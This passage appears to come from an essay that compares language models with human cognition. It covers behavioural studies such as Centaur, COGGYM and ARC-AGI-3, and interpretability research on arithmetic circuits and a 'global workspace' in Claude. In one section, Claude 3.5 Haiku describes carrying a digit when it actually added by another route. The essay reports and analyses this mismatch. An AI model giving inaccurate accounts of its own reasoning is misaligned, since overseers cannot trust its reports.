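| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems, a subject absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur predicted new people's choices better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment, though the improvement was modest. Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, which is what you would get by always giving the person's actual choice a probability of 64%. The psychologists' models had an average penalty of 0.56, which corresponds to 57%.

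In these tests, Centaur was given the person's choice on every earlier turn. Making all the choices itself is harder. When Binz and colleagues tested this with a slot-machine game, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In another game, some people plan ahead and others mostly repeat whatever earned a reward last time. Centaur's simulated players varied in much the same way.

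*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports less human behaviour from Centaur. In a game where the better option suddenly became the worse one, some runs of Centaur never adjusted. Centaur was also less accurate than people in a card-sorting test that wasn't part of its training, in which the correct rule changes without warning. It often stuck with an old rule or abandoned one that still worked. A model designed for the task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

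A model can predict people's choices well and still be a poor substitute for them. For example, a person choosing between slot machines might repeat their previous choice 80% of the time because one machine has been paying better. A model that simply predicts repetition will predict this person's choices well. But when it plays the game itself, it will usually repeat its own first choice, even if that machine pays nothing.

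### Does Centaur follow the task?

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, suggested that Centaur may rely on a shortcut of this kind. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this by altering the text in the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions in one version, kept only the record of button presses in another, and in a third replaced the instructions with a command to always choose J, whatever else the text contained.

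When the instructions were missing or misleading, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models in all four tasks. When it had only the button presses, it did so in two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and doesn't truly understand the instructions. But it predicted choices better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information they had removed.

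The command to choose J is weaker evidence than it seems, because the text that followed it still showed people pressing other buttons. Anyone predicting the next press would have concluded that these people weren't obeying the command, and ignored it too. Centaur's success when given only button presses is harder to explain away, at least for those two tasks.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data, then altered the text in 27 experiments for eight of them. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

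$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{penalty with altered text}}{\ln k - \text{penalty with original text}}.$$

Here *k* is the number of options, and ln *k* is the penalty for guessing, that is, giving them all the same probability. With two options, that penalty is 0.69. If a model's penalty rises from 0.49 to 0.59 when the text changes, its advantage over guessing falls from 0.20 to 0.10. It has kept half its advantage, so *R* is 0.5.

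Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage on average. But when Oh and Gobet replaced what people saw and the results of their choices with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", *R* fell to −0.12, and with only the button presses it was −0.26. So the shortcut that worked in a few tasks doesn't explain the models' success in general.

These negative values also suggest a problem with the test. A model that only lacked information could still guess, which would give an *R* of zero. A model does worse than guessing only if it is confident and wrong, so the altered text must have misled the models as well as removing information. Training new models on the vague text would show how much they could predict without the missing details. The original models do use those details, but probably depend on them less than the figures suggest.

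The order of events also affected the models' predictions mainly when it was relevant to the task. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, and shuffling the earlier sets barely changed the predictions. Shuffling did change the predictions in another experiment, where each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer.

We can't tell from these results how the models arrive at their predictions. With suitable training settings, a model with 0.6 billion weights predicted new people's behaviour in familiar experiments as well as Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. Larger models did better only on new experiments. Oh and Gobet use their models to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable, and don't offer them as theories of the mind. Psychologists can use these estimates to see how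 far their own theories fall short.

### How long people and models think

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave people and models seven kinds of reasoning problem, timing the people and counting the tokens in the models' chains of thought. Within each kind, problems that took people longer also tended to take the models more tokens. The kinds of problem also ranked in a similar order on both measures, with arithmetic among the lowest and puzzles about abstract visual patterns among the highest.

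This similarity is interesting because developers train reasoning models mainly to get the right answers, not to match how long people take. But much of the similarity could come from the problems themselves. Adding two eight-digit numbers takes more steps than adding two two-digit numbers, whether with a pencil or an abacus, so people using either would be slow on many of the same sums.

To infer someone's method from how long they take, we need problems that take equally long by one method but not by another. With a pencil, 21 + 4 is about as easy as 21 + 3, because neither involves carrying. On a soroban, you add 3 by pushing up three lower beads. To add 4, you bring down the five-bead and take one lower bead away, because only three lower beads are free. If someone is reliably slower at 21 + 4, that is some evidence that they are using or imagining a soroban. A general correlation between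 thinking times can't provide such evidence.

Centaur shows that a model can predict which choices take people longer without responding at human speed itself. Binz and colleagues found that people took longer over choices when Centaur was less certain what they would do. But *Science* (2025) reported critics' complaints that Centaur had superhuman reaction times and could recall far more digits than people can.

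### Decoding likely and unlikely sentences

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues looked for errors that language models would make because they had learned to predict text. One task was to decode sentences written in a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". GPT-4 decoded 51% of the sentences correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though decoding each letter took the same work in both cases.

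A system that combines the coded letters with its expectations about text would make this kind of error. Suppose the letters favour a rare word over a common one by 20 to 1, but the common word appears 100 times as often in that context. The combined evidence then favours the common word by 5 to 1, and the system writes a sensible sentence that differs from the coded one.

A careful person with a table of letters should do about equally well on both kinds of sentence. A person in a hurry might not, since people also overlook misprints when they know what a sentence should say. The experiment compared different sentences and didn't test people, so it can't show how much larger the effect is in GPT-4 than in people. But it is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't just applying the rule letter by letter.

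McCoy and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 was much more accurate than the earlier models, but its accuracy still ranged from 92% on likely sentences to 47% on unlikely ones, and it tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. Learning to work step by step had reduced the influence of pretraining but not removed it.

These results are old, and current models may do better. Many assistants can also write and run a short program that shifts the letters, and the program works equally well on any sentence. The error would then disappear because the system had changed its method, even if the network's bias toward likely text were as strong as before.

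### Judgements across hundreds of experiments

Researchers can make models look very human, or not, by choosing which few tasks to test. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by comparing 50 models with people across 258 experiments from 100 published papers. Most of the experiments tested common sense, such as judging how much each person is to blame for an accident, what a speaker meant, or where a falling object will land. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so the researchers measured how closely a model's answers matched people's.

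For each experiment, the researchers calculated the correlation between people's average answers and the model's, then squared it to get *R*². A value of 1 means one set of averages perfectly predicts the other. To find out how consistent people were, the researchers split the participants into halves and compared the halves.

| Material | Best model compared with people | People compared with people |
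|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The human figures come from people who took part in the same study, which makes them a demanding standard. Wu and colleagues also recruited 521 new people to repeat 15 of the experiments. Their answers matched the original ones with an average *R*² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same experiments. This gap is smaller than the one in the table, but still large.

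*R*² also does not capture some kinds of difference. If people give three drivers 20, 40 and 60 points of blame, and a model gives them 60, 70 and 80, *R*² is 1 even though the model assigns much more blame. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the full range of answers. Because a model gives nearly the same answer each time, while people disagree, they had to ask each model to state how the answers would be distributed. This may measure how well a model predicts people's opinions more than how it forms its own.

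Wu and colleagues argue that better reasoning doesn't explain why the models differ from people. In the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people got 79% right and Gemini 73%, and Gemini's answers were most like people's where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs. So in these experiments, its errors probably made it less like people. But 11 experiments are too few to rule out a different explanation for the other 247.

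The models' training data might also have included the original papers. Gemini could name the exact paper from the experimental materials in about 17% of cases, but its answers in those cases were not significantly closer to people's.

Gemini matched people least well on physical reasoning, with an average *R*² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. Larger models were generally more like people, but progress was much slower than on tests of mathematics and programming. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers can train models on endless mathematical problems because a computer can check the answers, whereas it can't check how much blame a driver deserves.

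*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) gives a further reason to think the kind of training matters. Binz and many of the researchers behind Centaur compared models' behaviour with people's, before and after post-training, and found that post-training consistently made the models less human-like. Models with only pretraining became more human-like with each generation, but post-training reduced this likeness more in newer models than in older ones.

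Both findings can be true. A finished assistant may resemble people more than its predecessor did because its pretraining was better, but less than it would have without post-training. This fits the view that predicting human text makes models more like people and later training makes them less so, although the evidence is about the models' choices and judgements, not their goals. If developers keep increasing post-training, larger models might stop becoming more human-like.

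### Equal scores from different methods

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews experiments on language and reasoning and concludes that language models often match or beat people at language tasks but process language quite differently. In one of his best examples, models' ratings of how natural a sentence sounds can be very similar to people's, with a correlation as high as 0.89.

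When people read other text before a sentence, they rate bad sentences a little higher and good ones a little lower, perhaps because they have less attention to spare. In an experiment Lappin describes, Jang and colleagues showed people a picture instead of a text. The picture had almost no effect on people's ratings, but it moved the models' ratings towards the middle, much as text does to people's. Lappin attributes this to people being able to set a picture aside when they judge a sentence, while a model includes it in the calculation with everything else.

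If the researchers had tested only sentences without pictures, they would have seen the high correlation but missed this difference. Two methods that give the same answers under the usual conditions can give different ones when the conditions change.

In a more worrying example from Lappin's review, Albaqshi and colleagues tested models from around 2024 on quizzes in which doctors diagnose a patient from brain scans and a written description. Claude 3.5 got 76.8% right, better than two of the three medical experts. It got the same score when the researchers took the scans away. Someone who saw only the first score might have trusted the model to read scans, although it could apparently do as well from the text alone.

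Mitchell, who described four fallacies about AI in 2021, gives a similar example in "Jagged Intelligence", a June 2026 essay in *The Yale Review*. A neural network classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly by detecting rulers. Doctors tend to measure lesions they are worried about, so rulers appeared more often in photographs of malignant ones.

Lappin also concludes that models rely mainly on recognising patterns and are poor at general reasoning. This part of his case is weaker because many of the results come from old models such as BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o. In one study, models had to find the shortest route through a set of points, and did worse as the number of points grew. The researchers didn't test people, who would presumably do worse too.

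### Failures caused by the test

A low score can mislead as much as a high one. Lappin describes a 2022 study by Lakretz and colleagues in which language models did worse than chance on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", although "cabinet" is closer. People generally did better. The models seemed unable to handle a phrase nested inside another phrase.

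The original comparison was unfair because, as Andrew Lampinen pointed out, people in such experiments receive instructions and the models had received none. In 2024 he gave two models a pair of examples before each test. The smaller model did at least as well as people, and the larger one beat them on nearly every type of sentence. Both models were much larger than those in the earlier study, so the examples may not account for the whole improvement.

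Tests of whether models understand other people's beliefs raise a similar problem. In one classic test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. A child who understands beliefs will say that this person expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 gave the right answer, but Keller and Eisenmann describe how Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent and found that the model often still answered "chocolate". It seemed to have learned the usual answer without understanding what the person could see.

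Another group of researchers then told the models outright that the person can see the popcorn through the transparent bag. This removed many of the errors. The models could keep track of the person's belief, but often failed to work out that the bag's transparency would affect it. Most people wouldn't need this hint, so the models still differed from people, but not in the ability the test was meant to measure.

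Tests designed for people also assume things that may not be true of models. If a lawyer passes the bar exam, we can infer that she can do other legal work, partly because she can't have memorised thousands of books. Mitchell warns that the same score may not predict what a model can do. This is a reason to write new questions, as some of the researchers who studied beliefs did, and to change details that shouldn't affect the answer.

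### Uneven abilities

Language models do very well at some tasks and poorly at others that people find no harder. Mitchell and many others call this *jagged intelligence*. She cites a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count, but a model that subtracts the five gets 185. All the models in the study did substantially worse when problems included details like this.

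Mitchell takes such errors as evidence that any models of the world these systems have are "not like ours". This is plausible, but uneven abilities alone don't establish it. As Moravec's examples suggest, people's abilities would also look very uneven if we ranked tasks by how hard they are for a computer. The mismatch could come from differences in how models and people think, what they have practised, or the form in which they receive the task.

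Some gaps between models and people can also close quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all the games. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so a score of 1% doesn't mean it solved 1% of the games.

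The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. In July, the foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the software the foundation uses to compare systems on equal terms.

The foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with different software, which included features OpenAI designed to manage which information the model has available as it plays. It scored 99.9%. The model was the same both times, so its score depended heavily on how the test presented the games and how the record of earlier moves was handled. People use their own memory when they take the test, and it isn't obvious which software makes the comparison fairer.

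Anyone who argued in March that language models could never learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people would have been wrong by September. But we can infer little from the scores about how GPT-6 Astra plays, because the test counts the actions a player takes in the game, not the thinking between them. A model that considers thousands of possible rules before each move could finish in the same number of moves as a person who tries a few likely ones. Developers may also have trained their newer models on many similar games, in which case a high score would partly reflect practice.

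Closing a performance gap between models and people can therefore remove evidence that they think differently without providing evidence that they think alike. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov at chess but didn't think like him.

### Using behaviour to rule out methods

We can still learn something about method from behaviour if the possible methods would lead to different answers. In an example from Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product good or bad. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie.

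This rule explained people's choices better than the three in the original study, but Centaur predicted them better still. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Someone who strictly followed the rule would never do this, so the rule couldn't fully describe how people chose.

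The researchers replaced the rule with a weighted average that always includes both the number of good ratings and the reliability of the experts. The average predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur and, unlike Centaur, is simple enough to understand. The same approach would work for a language model. Researchers could write down several methods the model might be using, find problems on which those methods give different answers, and see which answers the model gives.

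Experiments comparing models with people can narrow down the methods people might use to make choices without necessarily identifying the right one. For example, a person who always uses a weighted average of experts' ratings might be hard to distinguish from one who sometimes counts the ratings and sometimes follows the best expert. With enough carefully chosen problems, researchers might be able to tell the two apart, but a method nobody has thought of could still produce the same answers.

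## What measurements inside models show

People who design behavioural tests can rule out only the methods they think of. With a language model, researchers can also look for the method the model uses, because they can record every number the network calculates, change some of them and run the same text through it again. Neuroscientists can do only a crude version of this with a living brain.

### Finding a representation and changing it

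Suppose researchers ask Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answers "Soccer", they find a pattern of activity associated with that word. The pattern could cause the answer, or it could only reflect a choice made elsewhere in the network, as a scoreboard shows the score of a match without affecting it.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers tested whether the soccer pattern helped to produce Claude's answer or only reflected it. They replaced it with an equally strong pattern for "rugby" and left everything else as it was. Claude then said it had thought of rugby, so the pattern must have helped to produce the answer.

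The same test can uncover steps that a model doesn't write down. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could recall the answer from having read that exact question, or it could first work out that the state is Texas. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers found activity for "Texas" in Claude and replaced it with activity for "California". The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so the model was using the state to find the capital.

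Researchers can also remove a pattern without replacing it (ablation) or strengthen one (steering). Both can push a network into a condition that never occurs in normal use. A pattern that changes the answer only at many times its usual strength may do little in an ordinary conversation.

### Adding on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the complete method a very small network had learned for adding numbers when the total starts again from zero at 113. Hours on a clock start again at 12 in the same way, so seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

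You can add seven hours to 8 o'clock using angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 o'clock is at 240 degrees and seven hours add 210, which makes 450. Subtracting a full circle of 360 leaves 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this method with a slide rule, which adds by placing one length after another.

The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, and combines two numbers with a formula from school trigonometry,

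$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$

and a similar one for the sine. It then compares the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer. On the clock, the right answer scores cos 0° = 1, while 2 o'clock and 4 o'clock each score cos 30° = 0.87.

With 113 positions on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network uses five circles instead. Adding one to a number moves it 14/113 of the way round the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 or 52 113ths of the way round the others. The score for an answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* is roughly

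$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k (a+b-c)}{113}\right), \quad k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52.$$

The right answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5. An answer wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 on the first circle but −0.99 on the second, and its total is only 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by ablation. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, but slightly better than before when they removed the other 95%. Researchers rarely get such complete evidence about how a network works.

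The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got nearly all of these right by memorising them, but failed on the rest. Only after about 10,000 passes through the training sums did it get nearly all the others right too. Its scores on the training sums were almost perfect both before and after its method changed, so they couldn't reveal the change. The researchers measured the network's internal activity and could see the new method developing gradually before the scores on unfamiliar sums jumped.

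Hardly anyone would choose to add this way, and nobody programmed the network to do it. But networks don't always learn this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. The original network also learned from bare symbols, so it can't show how a model trained on human writing would add.

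### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a publicly released Anthropic model. In one test, they had it add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. According to Anthropic's summary, the model used two paths at the same time, one to estimate the total and the other to work out its exact last digit.

If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95, because any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5. A system can therefore add this way without carrying digits.

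When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that help. So a person and a model can explain a sum in the same way, even though only the person's explanation is accurate.

The model's mistakes might not have revealed its method either. Someone who forgets to carry would answer 85, but so would a system that got the last digit right but estimated the total ten too low.

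The false explanation is not in itself a sign of an alien mind. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point out that people also often invent explanations of their own mental processes, and suggest that models may have a similar gap between what they do and what they report. People also estimate a total and check its last digit, for example when looking over a restaurant bill, but most people who add 36 and 59 don't do both at once as their main method.

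### Six months after August

Researchers can find a clear representation inside a model and still easily guess wrong about how the model uses it. For example, Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller version of the model that Centaur was built on, represents the months as points on a circle. If you ask it which month is six months after August, you might expect it to find the answer by moving halfway round the circle to February.

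Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that a model works out which month comes six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It uses the same 28 artificial neurons for this as for ordinary sums and questions about days of the week. A network has a limited number of weights, so training may favour using one mechanism for several tasks.

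Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the same research, explains that Llama represents each number on several circles, each of which records a remainder. The number 17 is at position 1 on a circle of 2, at position 2 on a circle of 5, at position 7 on a circle of 10 and at position 17 on a circle of 100. To add 8 and 6, the model works on the circles separately:

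| Circle | 8 becomes | 6 becomes | Sum on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The three small circles can't distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, and Goodfire thinks the large one is somewhat imprecise. Together, the four circles determine the answer, much as Claude's estimate and exact last digit did. When the researchers steered all the circles at once, the month in Llama's answer changed accordingly. But they had to make the circles many times stronger than usual, and Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete".

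Whether a machine's method resembles ours can depend on how much detail we describe it in. Llama's general approach is one that people use. To find the month six months after August, someone might treat August as 8, add 6, subtract 12 and get 2, which is February. But Llama does the addition by moving round several circles at once, which nobody does. Its circles of 2, 5 and 10 fit our habit of counting in tens, which it presumably learned from our writing.

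### Shared concepts and planned rhymes

Language models can use the same internal concepts in several languages. When researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, much of the same activity for smallness and oppositeness appeared each time. This led to activity for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of internal features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. People who speak several languages presumably share concepts between them too.

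The same researchers gave Claude the first line of a poem, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activity for "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the second line, and the line ended with that word. The researchers had expected Claude to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they removed the activity for "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

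The researchers found that Claude plans, though they had set out to show that it didn't. Their guess was reasonable, since the model produces one token at a time, but a system can do that and still prepare for a later word, as people do when they speak. This is another prediction about a machine that went wrong because people inferred its method from an obvious fact about how it was built.

These studies cover very little of what a model does. Anthropic reports that the method captured only a fraction of the computation even for short texts, and that understanding the results for a few dozen words took a few hours. Researchers also chose the tasks, and they are likely to find something familiar in a task with a recognisable intermediate step, such as Texas or a rhyme.

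### A workspace for words

Your brain is controlling your posture as you read this sentence, without your having to think about it. In *global workspace theory*, first proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, the brain consists largely of specialised systems that work separately and without our awareness. When a piece of information enters a shared workspace, all these systems can use it, so we can talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. The workspace can hold only a little at a time, which is supposed to explain why people concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

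In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Claude. People can usually put a conscious thought into words, so the researchers searched for activity that would make Claude more likely to say a particular word later.

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and chooses its next word from the activity in the last one. The researchers measured how a small change in the activity at an earlier layer affects the activity at the last layer, then averaged this over a thousand texts:

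$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}.$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the activity at layer ℓ and *h*<sub>final</sub> is the activity at the last layer, either for the same token or for a later one. The averaging matters because, in any single text, a pattern might make a word more likely for an accidental reason. The result is a list of words that the current activity would tend to make the model say. The researchers call this tool the J-lens, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for a table of such effects. They call the activity that the lens picks out the J-space.

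The J-lens often showed words that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 topped the list at successively later layers, though it wrote only 49. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers tried similar swaps on 50 questions, and 70% of the time Sonnet gave the answer they expected.

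They also gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Usual response | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Notice a French sentence inserted into it | Yes | Yes |

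All five tasks depended on the passage's language, but only the first three depended on the J-space. Counting also depended on the J-space in some tasks but not others. Claude can end a line of text at about the right width without any number appearing in the J-space. When Claude is asked how many characters a line has, numbers do appear there, and altering them changes its answer.

J-space activity makes up less than a tenth of the total at any layer, but it is unusually important when a model reports something. The researchers split the activity for various concepts into a J-space part, which typically had 6% or 7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

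When researchers removed the most active J-space patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But it failed nearly every question that required an unspoken intermediate step, and did worse than a smaller, unaltered model at summarising, translating and writing sonnets.

If a model reasons with the same patterns it uses to talk, teaching it what to say about a situation should affect what it does there. To test this, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the J-space patterns that this training had added.

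### How close is the likeness to a brain?

Anthropic invited the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of workspace theory, to comment on the research. They call the result a landmark because it provides a testable version of their theory that spells out a mechanism. They note that nobody designed the network to have a workspace and that its training didn't explicitly encourage one. As supporters of the theory, they had reason to welcome the result, but they also describe several differences between Claude and a brain.

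One difference is in how information enters the workspace. When an image is just strong enough to notice, brain activity tends either to die away quickly or to grow suddenly and spread, an effect called ignition. The first draft of the research did not test for anything similar. Gurnee and colleagues later gave Claude artificial mixtures of two country names. Activity in the early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about a third of the way through the network, it usually matched one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache consider this partial support for the likeness to the brain but still want a fuller test.

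Claude's workspace also seems to hold more than human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. About 25 words can be active in the workspace at once, but many of them belong to the same idea, as "whale", "fish" and "ocean" do, and a later analysis suggested about six separate ideas. When Claude had to keep a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, its performance got moderately worse.

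A third difference is that brain activity circulates in loops and continues when nothing is happening. A language model's activity passes through the layers once for each token and stops when the model stops writing. Dehaene and Naccache think the sequence of layers might partly serve the function of a loop, and so might the text the model writes, since it becomes input for the next token. They also mention that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events in its own life.

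So the likeness is mainly in how the system organises information, and much less in its physical parts. It could have arisen because a shared format helps any system that uses one fact for many purposes. It could also have come from learning to predict what people write, since people write down the thoughts they can put into words. The J-space is already present after pretraining, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

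The method will also always make the model look somewhat like us, because it describes the model's activity with words from the model's vocabulary, which are human words. In its basic form, it misses any concept that takes more than one token to express. The swap experiments show that these words matter to the model's answers, but they can't show how much the answers also depend on things that have no word.

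### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

If separately trained networks all came to represent the world in the same way, the world itself might be the reason. Huh and colleagues proposed something like this in 2024 and called it the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data and for different purposes. If the world does cause this convergence, our brains might represent it in the same way too.

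Researchers compare two networks by looking at relationships within each one, for example by checking whether inputs that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other. They can't match the networks' numbers one by one, because each network arranges its activity differently.

Scores for this kind of similarity can rise with the size of the networks even when larger networks are no more alike than smaller ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two small networks score 0.2 and two large ones score 0.6, but unrelated small networks would score 0.1 by chance and unrelated large ones 0.5. Both pairs are then only 0.1 above chance, so the large pair's higher score isn't evidence of convergence.

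Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the measures for scale in 2026. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the correction left much weaker evidence that networks converge on one overall arrangement, but the same things were still close neighbours in different networks. For example, two networks might both put cats next to dogs and buses next to trucks, but the animals might be closer to plants in one and closer to the vehicles in the other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić call their revised hypothesis the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

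Local agreement is still interesting because much of using a concept is treating similar things alike. Local agreement also fits the finding that people and language models judge musical notes similarly. But even if networks agreed completely with one another, they might not agree with us. They could have learned the same distinctions from the same human photographs and texts, in which case some of their agreement would come from us rather than from the world. Pierucci and colleagues point out that networks could also share a distinction that people don't make.

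Researchers can compare networks with people directly by recording someone's brain activity while they read or listen, then trying to predict it from a network's activity on the same material. Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothesis that features shared by many separately trained networks are especially likely to match the brain's responses, while features peculiar to one network may not. If so, convergence between networks would be some evidence that they resemble people.

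However, a network can predict brain activity well for uninteresting reasons. If someone's brain activity rises steadily through each sentence, a network could predict the rise without processing meaning as a brain does, because its own activity also depends on how far into the sentence a word is. Brain measurements taken a second apart also tend to be similar, so a test can be too easy if researchers fit the prediction to one moment and check it on the next. The network therefore has to predict more of the brain activity than simple features such as a word's position and length can, on passages that the researchers didn't use to fit the prediction. Even then, sharing a representation with the brain wouldn't prove that the network uses the same method, as Llama's circle of months shows.

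### Distinctions without a human concept

Most researchers who study the inside of models start with a human concept, such as refusal or the safety of a king in chess, and look for activity that matches it. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether models might also use distinctions that don't fit any human concept. They call these *xeno-representations*.

This claim is stronger than saying that AI will have ideas we wouldn't have thought of. We can often understand such ideas when someone explains them, as grandmasters could with some of AlphaZero's plans. A xeno-representation would be a distinction we could find, measure and alter without being able to say what it distinguished.

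Part of their case is a counting argument. They define a property as any set of a network's possible internal states. There are far more of these sets than short descriptions, so most properties have no short description.

A network of ten units that are each on or off has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible states. Each property of the network corresponds to the set of states that have it, so there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> properties, or about 10<sup>308</sup>. With 26 letters and a space, we can write only about 10<sup>286</sup> strings of 200 characters. Even if every string described a different property, nearly all the properties would be left without a description of that length. In a network whose activity could take any value, there would be more properties than finite descriptions.

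The argument is valid, but it applies equally to ten coins on a table. The coins also have 1,024 arrangements of heads and tails and about 10<sup>308</sup> properties, which doesn't mean they use concepts beyond our understanding. Most of these properties are arbitrary lists of arrangements that make no difference to anything. To find out whether a model uses an indescribable distinction, we need to know which properties training makes it depend on. Similarly, we can't infer which minds engineers will build from the size of the space of possible minds.

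Pierucci and colleagues accept this. They count something as a representation only if it is a stable part of the model's computation, and they say it is an empirical question whether any such representations lie beyond human concepts. They also expect much of a language model's activity to match human categories, because the model learns mainly from human text.

Their point about how researchers search is more persuasive. Looking only for concepts you can name will turn up no others, so the familiar results of interpretability research are weak evidence that there is nothing unfamiliar to find. They suggest that researchers instead start from the model and look for a pattern that recurs reliably and changes the model's behaviour when altered, but for which every proposed description is poor or inconsistent.

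A pattern could meet these conditions and people could still come to understand it. Someone who found the five circles in the network of Nanda and colleagues without recognising the trigonometry might have been unable to explain what they were for. People also learn new concepts. Russian speakers have separate basic words for light and dark blue, and English speakers can learn the difference without much trouble. So a failure to describe a pattern doesn't show that no human concept could fit it.

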